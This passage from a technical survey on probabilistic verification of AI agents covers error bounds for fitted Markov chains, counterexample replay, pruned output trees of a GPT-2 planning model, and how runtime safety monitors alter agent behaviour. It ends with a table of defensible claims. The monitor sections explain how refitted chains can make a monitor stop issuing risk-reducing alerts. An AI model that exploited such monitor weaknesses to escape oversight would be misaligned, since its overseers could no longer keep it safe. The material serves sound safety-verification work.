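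The horizon bound becomes useless for the probability of eventually reaching a state, because it keeps adding error after a run has ended. Suppose that at each step an agent finishes with probability 0.1, does something unsafe with probability 0.001 and otherwise continues. The chain's total risk is 0.0099. With a per-step error of ε = 0.001, the horizon bound allows a risk of 0.64 within 1,000 steps, although the average run lasts only about ten steps. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) describes the same problem for lower bounds, which fall to zero as the horizon grows. It solves this by applying the worst possible error at each step of the calculation. In the example, this means raising the unsafe probability to 0.002 and lowering the finishing probability to 0.099, which gives a total risk of 0.0198 with no time limit.

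A simpler bound gives the same figure. According to a theorem in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024), the error is at most ε times the expected number of steps until the run reaches the target or can no longer reach it. Here the bound is 0.001 × 9.9, or 0.0099. It holds only if the model correctly labels the states that cannot reach the target. Otherwise, a state that never leads to the target can count as similar to one that moves there with probability ε at each step, even though their probabilities of eventually reaching it are 0 and 1, however small ε is.

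**Deadlines.** The merged chain has the correct mean stay in X but wrongly passes the requirement to return to C within 20 steps, because that requirement depends on the distribution of stay lengths, not just their mean. A countdown helps only if the analyst estimates separate transition probabilities for each count. In this example, the estimated probability of leaving X would be 0.9 on the first step and 0.1 on each later step, and the chain would then give the right answer. *ProbGuard* adds its countdown to a chain it has already fitted, so the countdown tracks the deadline accurately but doesn't correct the chain's timing.

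**Repeated or permanent behavior.** Suppose an agent must eventually stay within its budget forever. If it never leaves the safe states in the chain but actually leaves them for good with probability 0.0001 per step, the true probability of meeting the requirement is 0 instead of 1. The value of ε alone therefore gives no guarantee. The result depends on which moves are possible at all, and *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (2016) explains that this can be learned from runs if the smallest transition probability is known. For example, if every possible move has a probability of at least 0.01, observing 459 departures from a state without seeing a particular move rules that move out with 99% confidence. The monitor in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) needs a similar lower bound to judge long-term properties from a single trace. Language models rarely have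 a useful lower bound, because softmax can give a token an extremely small probability without ever making it zero.

### False counterexamples and replay

A safety proof for a sound over-approximation carries over to the system and environment that the analyst described, but a violation found in the model may not exist in the real system. Suppose an agent can email public drafts to outsiders but not confidential ones, and the model puts both in a single state, "draft open". The model then contains a run in which the agent opens a confidential draft and emails it out. No real run does this, because the agent can only email the draft if it is public. Splitting the state into "public draft open" and "confidential draft open" removes the false counterexample. Repeatedly refining the model in this way is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

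One path is often not enough to explain a probabilistic violation. For example, four paths to an unsafe state, each with probability 0.03, together exceed a limit of 0.1, but none exceeds it alone. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, therefore use a small MDP as the counterexample and check whether the original system can reproduce its behavior. Finding the smallest such MDP is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm finds one from which nothing more can be removed.

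To replay a counterexample on a recurrent network that classifies sequences, one simply runs the network on the violating sequence and checks its output. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) learn an automaton from the network, model-check it and search for short counterexamples. They then generalize these by "pumping", or repeating a part of the sequence that returns the automaton to the same state, which can reveal a family of errors.

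An agent may behave differently each time, so one failed replay proves little. If a path has probability 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs will all miss it. Saving the complete state, including memory and files, before each doubtful move and restarting from there is more efficient. If the path consists of three moves with probability 0.1 each, 30 restarts before each move have a 96% chance of producing that move at least once. Forcing the agent to take an action tests what the environment would do next, but not whether the agent would choose that action.

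Searching old logs, as TriCEGAR does, is a weaker test, and Koohestani and colleagues state that it gives no guarantee about unobserved runs.

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, prune the tree of a language model's possible outputs but keep the original probability of every retained path, so any violation they find is real. They tested a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part and should put shaping first and finishing last. For the version trained on 1% of the data, the most probable violation they found on one input began with a finishing operation and had probability 0.0035. The model would produce that exact plan about once in 286 samples, but never if it always chose the most likely token.

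Finding no violation in the pruned tree is less informative than finding one. In the version trained on 10% of the data, no retained path broke the ordering rule, but the discarded paths had an average total probability of 15.5%. The true violation rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 15.5%. Expanding the most important discarded branches for five rounds reduced the median discarded probability from 16.3% to 12.0% on a sample of 50 inputs. Spieker and colleagues limited outputs to 20 tokens, so they did not test long generation.

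### When a monitor changes the agent

A property is verified only for a particular configuration of the system. At sampling temperatures up to 1.0, the planning model trained on 30% of the data had a certified probability of 0.9 or more of producing a correctly ordered plan for at least 97% of test parts. That share dropped sharply at a temperature of 1.3. Adding a monitor that intervenes changes the system more than changing the temperature does.

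Halting is the easier case because the agent behaves as before until the monitor stops it. If the chain is correct and the monitor halts every run whose estimated probability of staying safe falls below 0.9, at most 10% of runs can become unsafe. This limit doesn't apply to re-prompting, because the original traces contain no alerts, so the chain can't be used to predict how the agent will respond to one.

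If the abstract state doesn't record whether an alert was sent, a fixed chain such as ProbGuard's gives the same risk before and after the alert. Refitting the chain to logs from monitored runs can make the monitor stop sending alerts that reduce risk. Suppose the risk from a certain state is 14% without an alert and 3% with one, and the monitor sends an alert when the estimated probability of staying safe is below 0.9. The monitor always sends an alert from this state, so the risk in the new logs is 3%. The refitted chain then gives a 97% probability of staying safe, so the monitor stops sending alerts from this state and the risk returns to 14%.

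The analyst can fix this by adding "an alert has been sent" to the state and collecting new runs with the monitor on. Estimating how much the alert helps also requires comparable runs without an alert, which the analyst can get in a simulator by sending alerts at random.

Predictions about other design changes, such as the estimated effect of a fallback tool in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, have the same limitation. An agent that knows about the tool may also change how it plans, so the estimate can help researchers choose which change to test, but they still need to run the test.

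### What the analyst may claim

The table assumes that the state labels are correct. For fitted chains, the analyst must also allow for the sampling error discussed earlier.

| Finite model | Property | Claim about the real system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted chain with unknown ε | Deadline, rare event or prediction during a run | A forecast to test on held-out runs, with no guarantee |
| Chain fitted by plain counting to a long trace | Mean length of a stay in a state | An estimate that holds under the recorded conditions, even without the Markov property |
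| Chain within ε after every history | One move | Probability correct to within ε |
| Chain within ε after every history | Event or deadline within T steps | Probability correct to within 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ |
| Chain within ε after every history, with unreachable targets labeled | Event at any time | Probability correct to within ε times the expected number of steps |
| Chain within ε after every history | Repeated or permanent behavior | No claim without knowing which moves are possible |
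| System's probabilities at most 1 + η times the chain's after every history | Rare event within T steps | Risk at most (1 + η)ᵀ times the prediction |
| Sound over-approximation | Safety property proved | Holds for every run of the system and environment described |
| Sound over-approximation | Violation found | A possible failure, to be confirmed by replay |
| Pruned tree of a language model's output | Violation with probability p, and discarded probability r | Risk between p and p + r for that prompt, length limit and sampling method |
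| Exact product of the deployed controller and its environment | PCTL property | Holds if the environment model is correct |
| Chain fitted before a re-prompting monitor was added | Risk after an alert | No claim until fresh runs include the monitor |
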